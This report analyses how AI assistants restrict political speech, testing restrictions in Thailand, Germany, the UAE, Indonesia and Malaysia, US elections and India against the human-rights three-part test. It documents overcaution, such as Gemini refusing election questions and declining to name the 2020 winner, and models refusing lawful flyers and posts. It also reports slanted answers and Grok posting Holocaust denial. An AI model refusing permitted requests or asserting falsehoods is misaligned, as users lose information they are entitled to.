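| 3 | Gave Llama 2 extra training on such articles | Its answers in Chinese became more favourable to China's government, and the effect carried over to other languages |
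| 4 and 5 | Asked commercial models about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, using the team's own questions and real users' questions | Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons |
| 6 | Compared answers in the local language and in English for 37 countries | Answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free |

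The second study gives some evidence about training data that outsiders can't inspect. A model that can finish a slogan of the Chinese state was presumably trained on it, probably more than once. The third is the only experiment of the six that changes what a model learns, so it is the best evidence that state media can cause a slant. Other Chinese text, included for comparison, had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). The slant carried over most to languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, so people who read no Chinese could get answers influenced by Chinese state media.

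The sixth study extends the finding beyond China but shows only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ in other ways, and people there may also censor themselves on social media, which would affect the training text without involving any state outlet. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the team linked each language to one government by choosing countries that are home to at least 70% of its speakers. As an example of the result, Tang reports that when asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is generally not considered one. When asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on how one defines democracy.

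This can happen even when a government does not have AI in mind. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence of deliberate attempts to influence chatbots, though they expect governments to try. One member of the team told Princeton SPIA that models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers of a state newspaper usually know who publishes it, but users of an assistant get the same claims without that information.

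### State media in 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*) searched for state media in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training models, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They counted both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and used an existing database to tell them apart.

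Among the state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but all state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, although some outlets had changed status. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

Two changes caused the rise. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking the programs that collect web text. Publishers may have good reasons for this, such as wanting payment. But if independent outlets withdraw and controlled outlets don't, models will learn more of their news from governments, even if no government does anything new.

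Languages with little text on the web are much more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 6.8% of pages in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Controlled outlets accounted for more than half of the state media pages in each language. In Chinese the share was only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere, which made up most of their matches.

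State media can also affect answers after training, because many assistants search for documents and rely on what they find. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories such as Crimea. When they supplied four models with a country's state media, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with articles in English, which governments write largely for foreigners. Supplying media from all the claimants made answers more consistent between languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may judge sources better.

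### What the evidence says about causes

The studies can't show whether a particular refusal came from a company's decision, a government's request or something the model picked up in training, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

Regulation is the most plausible main cause of the Chinese models' refusals. Chinese law requires such restrictions, and the models refuse questions about China most often, in English as well as in Chinese. If the training text alone were responsible, the language of the question should matter more than Pan and Xu found. They add that ChatGLM, which came out before China's 2023 rules took effect, refused far less than later Chinese models. But ChatGLM is only one model and had academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

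The American models are harder to explain. A company-wide policy of obeying foreign speech laws doesn't explain Google's results well, because Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the critical requests about restrictive jurisdictions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The results for Taiwan and Turkey also make it less likely that anyone programmed the models with a list of laws. More likely, training taught the models to avoid danger and controversy, and text about some countries contains more of both. The Oversight Board similarly suggests that weak associations in the training data could explain some of its results, while more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training.

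Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that state media can make a model more favourable to a government, but it doesn't show that state media makes a model refuse to write a flyer. A favourable view of the government also wouldn't explain why Llama 4 Maverick refused flyers about Xi while advising against supporting China's Communist Party.

A developer could find out much more by giving a model the same prompts before and after post-training. If the refusals appear only afterwards, the pretraining text can't be the whole cause, and the developer could look for the examples or ratings that produced them. Outsiders can make this comparison only where a company publishes both versions, and they can't see whether a government asked for the refusals.

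### A restriction that nobody wrote

The three-part test requires a state to justify a law. When an assistant refuses an Australian user's request because of something it learned in training, there may be no statute, no official who can give reasons, and no aim against which to judge whether the refusal is proportionate.

Such a refusal fails the test because no law provides for it, but an assistant's mistaken refusal to help with chemistry homework would fail for the same reason. Applied this way, the test would not distinguish censorship from error. If the test is instead held not to apply, because no state restricted anything, a government's restrictions could reach people abroad without anyone having to justify them, and a company would be better off not knowing why its model refuses.

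The UN Guiding Principles avoid both results because they concern a company's effects on people and don't require intent. A company can harm someone's rights by accident, and due diligence exists partly to find such harms. The Oversight Board takes this approach. It doesn't accuse any company of deliberate censorship, but it warns that without due diligence, developers risk extending illegitimate restrictions worldwide. After the Board's study and that of Liu and colleagues, a developer can't easily claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

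To tell which accidental refusals matter, the company can apply the three-part test hypothetically, asking whether the state could justify a law that required the same refusal for the same user. Australia could not plausibly claim that a law against flyers criticising the King of Thailand was necessary, but it could easily justify a law against helping someone plan an attack on him. The company can apply this test without knowing what caused the refusal.

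However, the hypothetical is stricter than the standard companies usually have to meet. In the Black Pete case, the Oversight Board accepted that Facebook could ban images that a state could not. A company might likewise decide that its assistant should write no protest flyers about anyone. No government could order that, but the company could defend it as a choice about its product, and it would not be exporting one country's law. GPT-5.2's refusals come closest to such a uniform restriction. Yet it refused 24% of the requests about restrictive countries, not far below Gemini 3 Pro's 30%, so a Thai exile would gain little from this more even treatment. Comparing how an assistant treats different countries can reveal a restriction borrowed from one of them, but it can't show that a restriction applied equally to everyone is justified.

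The hypothetical works least well for slanted answers. A law requiring assistants to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English would clearly fail human rights standards. But a company whose model does this by accident has no rule to repeal, so it would have to change the model. It could add other sources to the training data, remove copies of state articles or correct the answers in post-training, and each of these requires someone to decide what counts as a balanced account of China's government.

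## Whether the test gives clear answers: six cases

Douek's objection was that if trained people can apply the three-part test to the same restriction and reach opposite verdicts, an AI company can pick the verdict that suits it. One way to check this is to apply all three conditions to real restrictions. A verdict here means the likely ruling of the UN Human Rights Committee on the law in question or, where a company acted on its own, on a law with the same effect. High confidence means a different ruling would be surprising, and low confidence means the Committee could rule either way.

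### Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy

Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to fifteen years for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, queen, heir or regent. Courts add up the terms for separate offences. In January 2021 a Bangkok court gave Anchan Preelert, a former civil servant, 87 years for sharing audio clips that criticised the monarchy, then halved the sentence because she had pleaded guilty.

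The law is public, but people can't tell from its wording what they may say. It doesn't define an insult. It doesn't mention former kings either, yet in 2013 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for remarks about a king who died in 1868.

Thailand classes the offence as one against the security of the kingdom, and protecting the king's reputation would also count as a listed aim. The law's main problem is necessity. In General Comment No. 34, the Committee says that people may criticise heads of state and that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. It also expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws (laws against insulting a monarch) and says prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation. Thailand already has a milder law, its ordinary defamation offence, which carries at most two years in prison. In 2017 the Committee told Thailand to review section 112.

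We are highly confident that Section 112 fails the test. A separate ban on threats would pass. An assistant may therefore refuse to write a death threat against the king, but the test does not support refusing to write a critical flyer or explain the arguments against the monarchy.

A relativist could reply that many Thais revere their king and want the law, but it is hard to find out how many. In January 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court ruled that the Move Forward party, which had won the most seats at the previous election, was trying to overthrow the system of government by campaigning to amend section 112. The court dissolved the party that August.

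### Germany's ban on Holocaust denial

Under section 130(3) of Germany's Criminal Code, a person who publicly approves of, denies or downplays the Nazi genocide can go to prison for up to five years, if the statement is of a kind that could disturb the public peace. The offence is reasonably clear, and the law exempts teaching, research and reporting. Its aims, which include protecting Jewish people from hatred, are among those the Covenant lists. It is harder to say whether Germany needs to punish denial itself, since it already punishes incitement to hatred.

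The Committee's main decision on the subject is Faurisson v. France (1996). In July 1990 France passed the Gayssot Act, which made it an offence to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Nazi leaders. Later that year Robert Faurisson, a French literature professor, told a magazine that the Nazis had not used gas chambers to kill Jews. A Paris court convicted and fined him.

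The Committee found no violation. It reasoned that his statements could strengthen antisemitic feeling and that the conviction protected Jewish people's right to live free from fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism. It said little about whether the conviction was necessary, beyond noting that nothing before it undermined France's case. It declined to judge the Gayssot Act in general and accepted that the Act might lead to violations in other cases. Thomas Buergenthal, a Committee member who had survived Auschwitz, took no part.

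Two other members, Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer, thought the Act too broad because it punished denial regardless of the speaker's intent or the likely effect. They still accepted this conviction because Faurisson had implied that the victims had made up the story.

Fifteen years later, the Committee said in General Comment No. 34 that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant, which permits no general ban on "an erroneous opinion or an incorrect interpretation of past events". A footnote to this passage cites Faurisson, but the Committee did not explain whether it had changed its mind.

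Defenders of the German law respond that denial is a false statement of fact and not an opinion, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994. They also argue that the law bans only denial that could disturb the peace. The same court weakened this second argument in 2018, when it held that denying the genocide normally meets this condition by itself.

The Committee would probably uphold a conviction for denial that presents the genocide as a Jewish invention. It is unclear whether it would uphold a conviction for bare denial, so any verdict on the law as a whole is very uncertain. Relativists and defenders of sovereignty would find the case much easier, because Germany adopted the law democratically and in response to its own history.

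The law also applies only to statements made publicly or in a meeting, so a private answer to one user probably falls outside it. An assistant that refused to tell a German student what deniers claim, and how historians know they are wrong, would be more restrictive than German law.

### Emirati limits on information about homosexuality

The United Arab Emirates mostly relies on general rules here, such as a provision in its 2021 cybercrime law against online material that harms public morals. A company can't tell from such a rule whether its assistant may define the word "gay", so in practice it finds out from officials. In June 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had hidden the results for more than 150 search terms, including "lgbtq" and "pride", from users in the UAE after the authorities threatened the company with penalties.

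Legality is therefore doubtful, and so is the aim. Public morals are on the list of permitted aims, but in Fedotova v. Russia the Committee refused to let a state single out speech about homosexuality. The European Court of Human Rights went further in Macatė v. Lithuania (2023), which concerned a book of fairy tales that included same-sex couples. The authorities had made the publisher label the book as potentially harmful to children under 14, and the Court held unanimously that even a label, short of a ban, violated freedom of expression. It found that the authorities had no legitimate aim. This matters for AI companies that hope to satisfy everyone with a notice, because a notice that describes a group of people as harmful can also be a violation.

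The necessity requirement adds little after that, although applying it shows how much a ban on information would cover. Under such a ban, an assistant could not tell a man in Dubai about HIV prevention for gay men or the legal risks he faced. The obvious milder rule would limit sexually explicit material, regardless of the sex of the people in it.

A ban on information about homosexuality fails the test (high confidence). A rule on explicit material that treats everyone alike would probably pass. Because the UAE never joined the Covenant, companies can use this result only as a guide.

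This case divides the positions more sharply than any other. A relativist can point to a religious tradition that most Emiratis share, and a defender of sovereignty can add that the country never agreed to the Covenant. But gay Emiratis belong to the same culture, and the ban would leave them without information.

### The blocking of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's assistant, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both governments restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised new safeguards.

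This restriction has the best aim of the six. Fake sexual images of real people violate their privacy and reputation, and Indonesia's communications minister called them a serious violation of human rights. A law against making them would easily pass the test, and so would an assistant's refusal to produce them.

The blocks themselves are harder to assess. Indonesia cited a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep out prohibited content. The regulation defines this so broadly that it includes anything that disturbs the public. Malaysia's communications law covers "grossly offensive" material, another vague phrase. Both rules were clear enough as applied to sexual deepfakes, but a government could use either of them against an assistant that criticised it.

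The Committee's objection to generic bans counts against the necessity of both blocks, because they also cut off Grok's answers about chemistry and politics. An order to switch off image editing would have been milder. Malaysia could say that it had tried milder measures. Its regulator sent the company notices on 3 and 8 January and found that the company, in its replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. On 9 January X restricted image generation, but paying subscribers could still use it.

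A short block probably passes the test if it follows ignored warnings and ends once the company fixes the problem, though confidence in this judgment is only moderate. The argument is stronger for Malaysia than for Indonesia, which blocked Grok first and with less public evidence of earlier steps, although only Indonesia has joined the Covenant. An indefinite block would fail. Defenders of sovereignty would also accept the short block, but more quickly, because they would not ask whether the governments had tried anything milder.

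### An assistant that won't discuss elections

Google restricted election questions on its chatbot, though no law required it to. It announced the policy in December 2023. By the following March, Google had begun to apply it in the United States and India "out of an abundance of caution", according to Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. When someone asked about an election, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search.

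The policy does badly on legality, even in the looser sense that applies to companies. 9to5Google noted that Google confirmed it had not blocked every election question but gave no examples of permitted ones. Users could not have guessed where the boundary lay. The AI Incident Database records that Gemini would not answer "tell me about President Biden". Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports that Gemini also cited its election policy when a reporter asked about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

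The aim is respectable, because a wrong polling date can keep someone from voting. A study reported by Nix (2026) in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* found that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Chatbots were still making mistakes about voting in November, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

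But these errors about voting procedures don't justify refusing to say who the president is. Companies have also found milder measures. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI draws on data from the nonprofit Democracy Works and that Anthropic shows banners linking to the same group's voting guide. By June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, were also answering election questions. For the midterms, Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* lists narrower steps, such as limits on making misleading election images.

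A law with the same effect as the 2024 policy would fail the test (high confidence). Google's own policy probably fails too, as a company rule, because it was much broader than the danger (moderate confidence). Google's case is less certain because models were worse in 2024 and the refusal was about as mild as a refusal can be. It was open, and it sent people to a search engine that worked.

The problem came back in October 2026, when AI Mode named the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but told users to look up the result for 2020. Molloy (2026) reported in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that journalists who connected through Taiwan, France and other countries were told who won in 2020, while those who connected through the United States were not. Google blamed a "technology gap" and appears to have fixed it, according to Bickerton (2026) in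 *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. Even if the refusal was accidental, it matched the wishes of a president who denies losing. No listed aim would support a law that hid the result of a past election from the citizens who voted in it.

No government openly asked for any of this, so a defender of sovereignty has nobody to defer to. A relativist also has no American custom to cite.

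### Disputed borders

In India, publishing a map of the country that differs from the official one is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. The official map shows all of Kashmir as Indian, including the parts that Pakistan and China control. A related offence is questioning India's frontiers in a way likely to harm its security. In April 2015 the government took the broadcaster Al Jazeera off the air for five days over maps of Kashmir.

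The map rule is the clearest of the six laws, because anyone can compare two maps. It is less certain that its aim is a permitted one. The European Convention on Human Rights lists "territorial integrity" as a reason to restrict speech, but the Covenant doesn't, so India would have to rely on national security. It could also cite its reservation to Article 19, because its constitution allows restrictions that protect the country's integrity.

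India would then have to identify a threat. A military map might matter to security, but an accurate account of who controls which valley gives Pakistan and China no new information. A ban on every other depiction would probably fail the test. Confidence in that conclusion is moderate, because the Committee has had few chances to rule on maps and the reservation gives India an argument. India could instead require assistants to show its claim alongside the others, or to label the border as disputed. A duty to include the official claim would probably pass.

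Maps differ from the other cases because the mapmaker has to draw the border somewhere. Google Maps has shown Kashmir as part of India to users in India and with dotted lines to many others. An assistant that answers in words can do better by describing the dispute in two sentences. A developer would have to check that those sentences stayed balanced, because when Li and colleagues gave models state media about disputed territories, the answers moved towards that state's claims.

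A defender of sovereignty would let India decide what Indians see. By the same reasoning, Pakistan could require maps showing its own territorial claims, and children in both countries would grow up unaware that the border is disputed.

### Where the test decides and where judges split

| Restriction | What decides it | Verdict | Confidence | Relativist or sovereignty view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
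| Thailand: insulting the monarchy | Necessity | Fails, except for threats | High | Would uphold it, though Thais can't freely debate the law |
| Germany: Holocaust denial | Necessity | Passes for denial that stirs hatred; unclear for bare denial | Low | Would uphold it |
| UAE: information about homosexuality | Aim | Fails | High | Would uphold it |
| Indonesia and Malaysia: blocking Grok | Necessity | Passes if short and preceded by warnings | Moderate | Same result, without the search for milder measures |
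| Refusal to discuss elections | Necessity, then legality | Fails as a law; probably fails as a company rule | High for a law, moderate for a company | No government or custom to defer to |
| India: official borders only | Necessity | Probably fails; a duty to add the official claim passes | Moderate | Would uphold it inside India |

Necessity decides most of these cases. Legality is often in doubt but seldom decides a case, because a government can fix a vague law by making it more precise. For example, a Thai law that listed every forbidden insult would still fail the necessity test.

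The test gives its clearest answers when a restriction protects a ruler from criticism or a majority from ideas it dislikes. It is less clear when a restriction protects people from a real harm and the dispute is about how much the speech contributes to it. That uncertainty is a serious limit, but the overall pattern partly answers douek, because most of the political refusals that the Oversight Board found concern criticism of rulers, where the test is clear. A company would have very little basis for defending those refusals under Article 19.

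Competent judges disagree about historical denial. The European Court of Human Rights regularly rejects complaints from people convicted of Holocaust denial. But in Perinçek v. Switzerland (2015) it decided, by 10 votes to 7, that Switzerland should not have convicted a Turkish politician who denied the Armenian genocide. The majority relied partly on the lack of a direct link between Switzerland and those events. In 2007, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on denying genocide but kept the ban on justifying it. These judges applied similar tests to similar laws, but they disagreed about whether denial is itself an attack on the victims' descendants, and no wording of the test can settle that.

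*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which proposes to test whether models recognise human rights violations, describes UN treaties and general comments as carrying "determinate legal force". Their force doesn't depend on opinion polls, but it isn't always determinate. Anyone writing a benchmark question about a German convicted of Holocaust denial would have to choose between *Faurisson* and General Comment No. 34 for the answer key, because the two conflict.

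### Informing, advocating and asserting

A verdict can also depend on what the user asks the assistant to do. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, distinguishes between a user who asks whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory and one who asks for a social media post arguing that it did. An assistant may answer the question with the most reliable information or the range of views. If it refuses to write the post, the company should be able to justify the refusal under human rights standards.

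Refusals to give information are the hardest to justify, because only the person who asked reads the answer. Even Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, the most defensible speech law among the six cases, does not justify hiding what deniers claim. An exception is information that is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Refusing a request for advocacy can be justified, because the user may publish the result. An assistant can reasonably decline to write a post that calls the Holocaust a hoax, or a leaflet that gives supporters of one party the wrong polling date. But this doesn't justify the Thai or Emirati restrictions. A petition to amend section 112 is advocacy of the kind that Article 19 protects most.

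The three conditions fit less well when an assistant states a falsehood as its own answer. In November 2025, Grok posted in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to their existing investigation into X. Stopping Grok from making this claim would deprive no user of information, so a company hardly needs Article 19 to justify the correction. A government can also demand falsehoods, for example by requiring an assistant to say that a disputed border is undisputed. Such a rule deprives users of accurate information even though it adds content, so it should have to pass the same test as a ban.

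A lot therefore depends on who decides what is false. Historians and courts have established the facts about Auschwitz in great detail, but the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. An official who wants to suppress one account of that origin will probably call it disinformation.

### Attempts to make the test checkable

A few researchers have tried to turn the test into questions that anyone can answer by reading a document. Global Partners Digital's *A framework for analysing disinformation laws and policies* (2023) did this for legislation. Its questions include whether a law exempts people who reasonably believed what they said, and whether an independent court decides what counts as disinformation. Neither question suits a chatbot, because a chatbot has no court and its beliefs, if it has any, are irrelevant.

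*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) applied Articles 19 and 20 to the usage policies of six chatbots as they stood on 8 January 2024. None of the policies both defined disinformation clearly and named the harm it might do, and none specified exactly which groups its hate speech rules protected. The chatbots also refused more than 40% of requests for controversial but lawful material, and would often argue only one side of a question. The paper described this evidence about the chatbots' responses as anecdotal.

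The Future of Free Speech repeated the exercise in 2025 with eight companies and more explicit criteria:

- **Legality, for hate speech:** does the policy state who it protects, why it restricts the content, what kind of content it covers, and which users are exempt?
- **Legality, for disinformation:** does it define the term and name the harm?
- **Aim:** does it state one of the aims in Article 19(3)?
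- **Necessity:** has the company publicly considered other tools, identified the least intrusive one, and assessed whether it works?

No company met the whole standard. Only Mistral, a French developer, gave a closed list of protected groups, but its terms of service contradicted the list with an "etc." Four companies gave some definition of disinformation. None stated a legitimate aim for all its restrictions. xAI had no policies on either subject, so the auditors marked these questions "not applicable".

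The auditors also sent each company's model 64 requests between August and September 2025, of which 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 for a Facebook post. The subjects included reparations for slavery, the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. These are the shares of requests that the models fulfilled:

| Company | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | All requests, February 2024 |
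|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Meta | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Google | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Six of the eight models explained every position. The other two, both Chinese, refused to give arguments only on subjects that are sensitive in China. Most refusals concerned the posts. The companies' models therefore distinguish informing from advocating roughly as the test suggests, though they also refuse some posts that are well within the law. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the auditors had added requests since then.

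The count probably understates how much the models withheld, because a model that added counterarguments still counted as having complied. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) reports a separate test by Princeton researchers in which some models asked for a post against a position wrote one in favour of it 22% of the time. The audit also used only English and sent each request once.

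The audit's scoring shows how hard it is to check necessity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got full marks on all three necessity questions, largely because they had reported on efforts to reduce refusals or engage with more viewpoints. Meta had reported that its model's refusals on debated political subjects fell from 7% to below 2%. That is welcome, but it doesn't show that Meta's hate speech rule is the least intrusive way to protect anyone. xAI, which had no rules to criticise, received 11 of 16 points for its terms and policies, more than any other company, and came first overall. Three months after the audit appeared, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's assistant over a problem with images. The audit covered only text, so it could not have detected that problem, but this kind of ranking rewards a company for having no policy even where human rights law would call for one.

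Other readers of the same kind of document have reached different conclusions. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five providers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google specifically banned spreading misinformation. The Future of Free Speech also counted DeepSeek, because it used a broader definition that included any rule against misleading people. *Terms of (dis)service* makes the opposite criticism, that chatbot companies' approach to misinformation is inadequate and likely to get worse as they dismantle safety policies. Auditors disagree about whether companies restrict too much or too little because they expect false information to do different amounts of harm.

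The latest attempt is Calvet-Bademunt's 2026 paper *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, which offers checkable criteria for rules on misinformation and disinformation. The criteria are meant for the engineers and policy staff who write such rules and the guidance for enforcing them. Calvet-Bademunt applied them to the public policies of eight leading providers as of 21 January 2026 and found three recurring faults. Prohibitions were vague, companies did not properly explain what harm they expected, and they said little about less restrictive alternatives.

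These faults correspond closely to legality, aim and necessity, and a company could correct them all with better drafting. Users would then at least know the rule and could argue with the reasons. But criteria of this kind measure whether a company has explained its rule, and a company can carefully explain a bad rule. They also can't cover a restriction that appears in no policy. An American who read Google's published rules would not have learned that AI Mode would decline to name the winner of the 2020 election, and a Thai user who reads Anthropic's usage policy will not learn that Claude refuses to write flyers about the king.

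## What a company can do when local law fails the test

A government whose law fails the three-part test will usually enforce it anyway, so a company still has to decide what to do. Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies should obey the law while looking for ways to honour human rights, which leaves much of that decision open. *The GNI Principles* and *Implementation Guidelines*, both by the Global Network Initiative coalition, give more practical guidance. The coalition wrote both for technology companies in general, and its 2025 policy brief applies them to AI services.

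The guidelines don't rank a company's options. This table runs from the least resistance to the most, and the last column extrapolates to assistants.

| Option | What the Global Network Initiative asks of companies | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Seek a written, specific order | Ask for the legal basis, the agency and the responsible official's name and signature; keep records of oral demands | Ask a minister who complains about an answer which law it broke |
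| Read it narrowly | Interpret the demand so as to minimise its effect on expression | Block an insult to the president but keep answering questions about the president |
| Confine it to the territory | Interpret the government's jurisdiction narrowly | Filter answers for users in that country and leave the model's weights alone |
| Tell the user | Give clear, prominent and timely notice, with the reason and the authority responsible | Put the notice in the affected answer |
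| Publish the demand | Disclose government interventions where feasible | Post the order, or at least its subject and legal basis |
| Challenge it in court | Do so in appropriate cases, chosen for their severity, cost and chance of success, among other things | Contest an order to avoid a politician's name |
| Decline to build the feature | Make no voluntary agreement to limit users' expression in ways that conflict with the principles | Refuse to train a national version |
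| Leave the market | Assess the effects on human rights before entering or leaving | Withdraw the assistant, or only its riskiest features |

A company can take the first five steps and still do everything the government wants. These steps make the restriction smaller and easier to see, which has some value, but they don't remove it.

### Written orders and informal complaints

Yahoo received a written demand for a user's account details in China in 2004, but having the demand in writing did not protect the user. The journalist Shi Tao had used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website notes on a Communist Party instruction about press coverage of the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. State security officers asked Yahoo's Beijing office for the account's details, and the office provided them. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

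Yahoo's general counsel told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had not known what the investigation was about. The following year the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, published the demand. It mentioned suspected leaking of state secrets, a charge China often brings against journalists, so Yahoo's Beijing office had enough information to see the danger. The Global Network Initiative now wants a sufficiently senior manager to oversee how a company handles such demands.

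In India, by contrast, the pressure on Google in February 2024 began in public. Replying to a user's post on X, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar called Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi illegal. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar later told *The Times of India* that Google had apologised.

Google did not publicly dispute the legal claim, though Article 19 strongly protects criticism of a head of government. Google's refusal to discuss Indian elections may have been unrelated, because it had announced that policy before the dispute. In a similar case in March 2025, Indian media reported that officials had contacted X about Grok's abusive and political answers in Hindi but had not sent a formal notice.

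If a company asks for a written order, an annoyed official may issue one that is broader than the original complaint. But without a written order, the company has nothing to interpret narrowly or challenge in court, and users can't find out who wanted the change.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

Turkey has gone further than India by using its courts. In July 2025 a court blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities identified about 50 posts that they said insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values (Reuters, *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, 2025). A minister said Turkey had not banned Grok entirely but might restrict it further, and that officials would talk to X.

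xAI said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Newswav's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok*. Grok had also been praising Hitler that week, so the company had other reasons to act. A filter like that would presumably affect Grok's posts everywhere, whereas the court could only block them in Turkey.

Reuters called the July order Turkey's first against an AI tool. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes a later analysis that found an earlier order. Courts blocked 12 posts in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026, apparently in addition to the 50. The posts concerned allegations of favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas. Several involved deputy ministers or people close to the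 ruling coalition.

The courts cited national security and public order, but it is hard to see how a claim about somebody's diploma threatens either. Some of the allegations may be false, since Grok makes mistakes. If so, the people concerned could reasonably ask for a correction or sue for defamation, and a court would have to consider whether the allegation was true.

In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account. Grok posted that it had learned of the ruling from EngelliWeb, a Turkish project that tracks blocked content (Nazli, 2025, *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*). Nobody had enforced the order by August 2026.

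Blocking a post does not stop Grok from giving the same answer to the next person who asks, so a government may start demanding changes to the model. For xAI, training Grok to avoid a politician's name would be a larger concession than hiding a post in one country. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that the Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that stopping AI systems from responding on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

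### Blocking by country

In January 2012, Twitter (now X) introduced a tool for hiding posts in individual countries. Until then it could only remove them for everyone. That October it used the tool to hide a neo-Nazi group's account in Germany, where the authorities had banned the group, and left the account visible elsewhere. All four positions on local restrictions could accept this, because Twitter applied German law only in Germany.

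The same tool makes it easy to comply with bad orders. In August 2026, a Turkish court ordered X to restrict the campaign account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. X hid the account in Turkey, but said it disagreed with the order and challenged it in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu’s campaign account*). X had already challenged a May 2025 order against his main account, which had almost 10 million followers.

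The orders then multiplied. The Turkey Litigation Support Project's *TÜRKİYE’DE İNTERNET SANSÜRÜNE SON VERİLMELİ, PLATFORMLAR BU SANSÜRE ORTAK OLMAMALI*, a joint statement by human rights groups, counts orders against at least 1,270 X accounts in September 2026. X hid at least 90% of these accounts in Turkey, including those of news outlets, Amnesty International's Turkish branch and EngelliWeb itself. Meta hid several organisations' Instagram and Facebook accounts. In October, 21 organisations urged the platforms to resist the orders (Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026)). By the end of November, the three-month total had reached 4,947, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026).

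A platform that carries out nine out of ten orders gives a government little reason to be selective. But these figures don't prove that compliance encouraged more orders. Turkey might have issued them anyway, or blocked X altogether.

An AI company can limit a filter to one country in the same way. Many people in Turkey could still get past it because they use virtual private networks, which make them appear to be elsewhere. A virtual private network would not help them get past a refusal that the company had trained into the model.

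### When the notice is illegal too

LinkedIn's experience suggests that notices about restrictions can inform more people than those who receive them. In 2021, LinkedIn told several foreign journalists that it would hide their profiles in China because of "prohibited content". The journalists published the messages, and people who had never used LinkedIn in China learned what it was removing there. OpenAI's promised notices could have a similar effect if users share them.

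Governments can object to notices for the same reason. In 2012 Google began warning users in mainland China when a search term was likely to break their connection, but dropped the warning by the end of the year. For AI services, the Global Network Initiative calls for notifying users about restrictions "where legally possible", which leaves open what a company should do when the law forbids notice.

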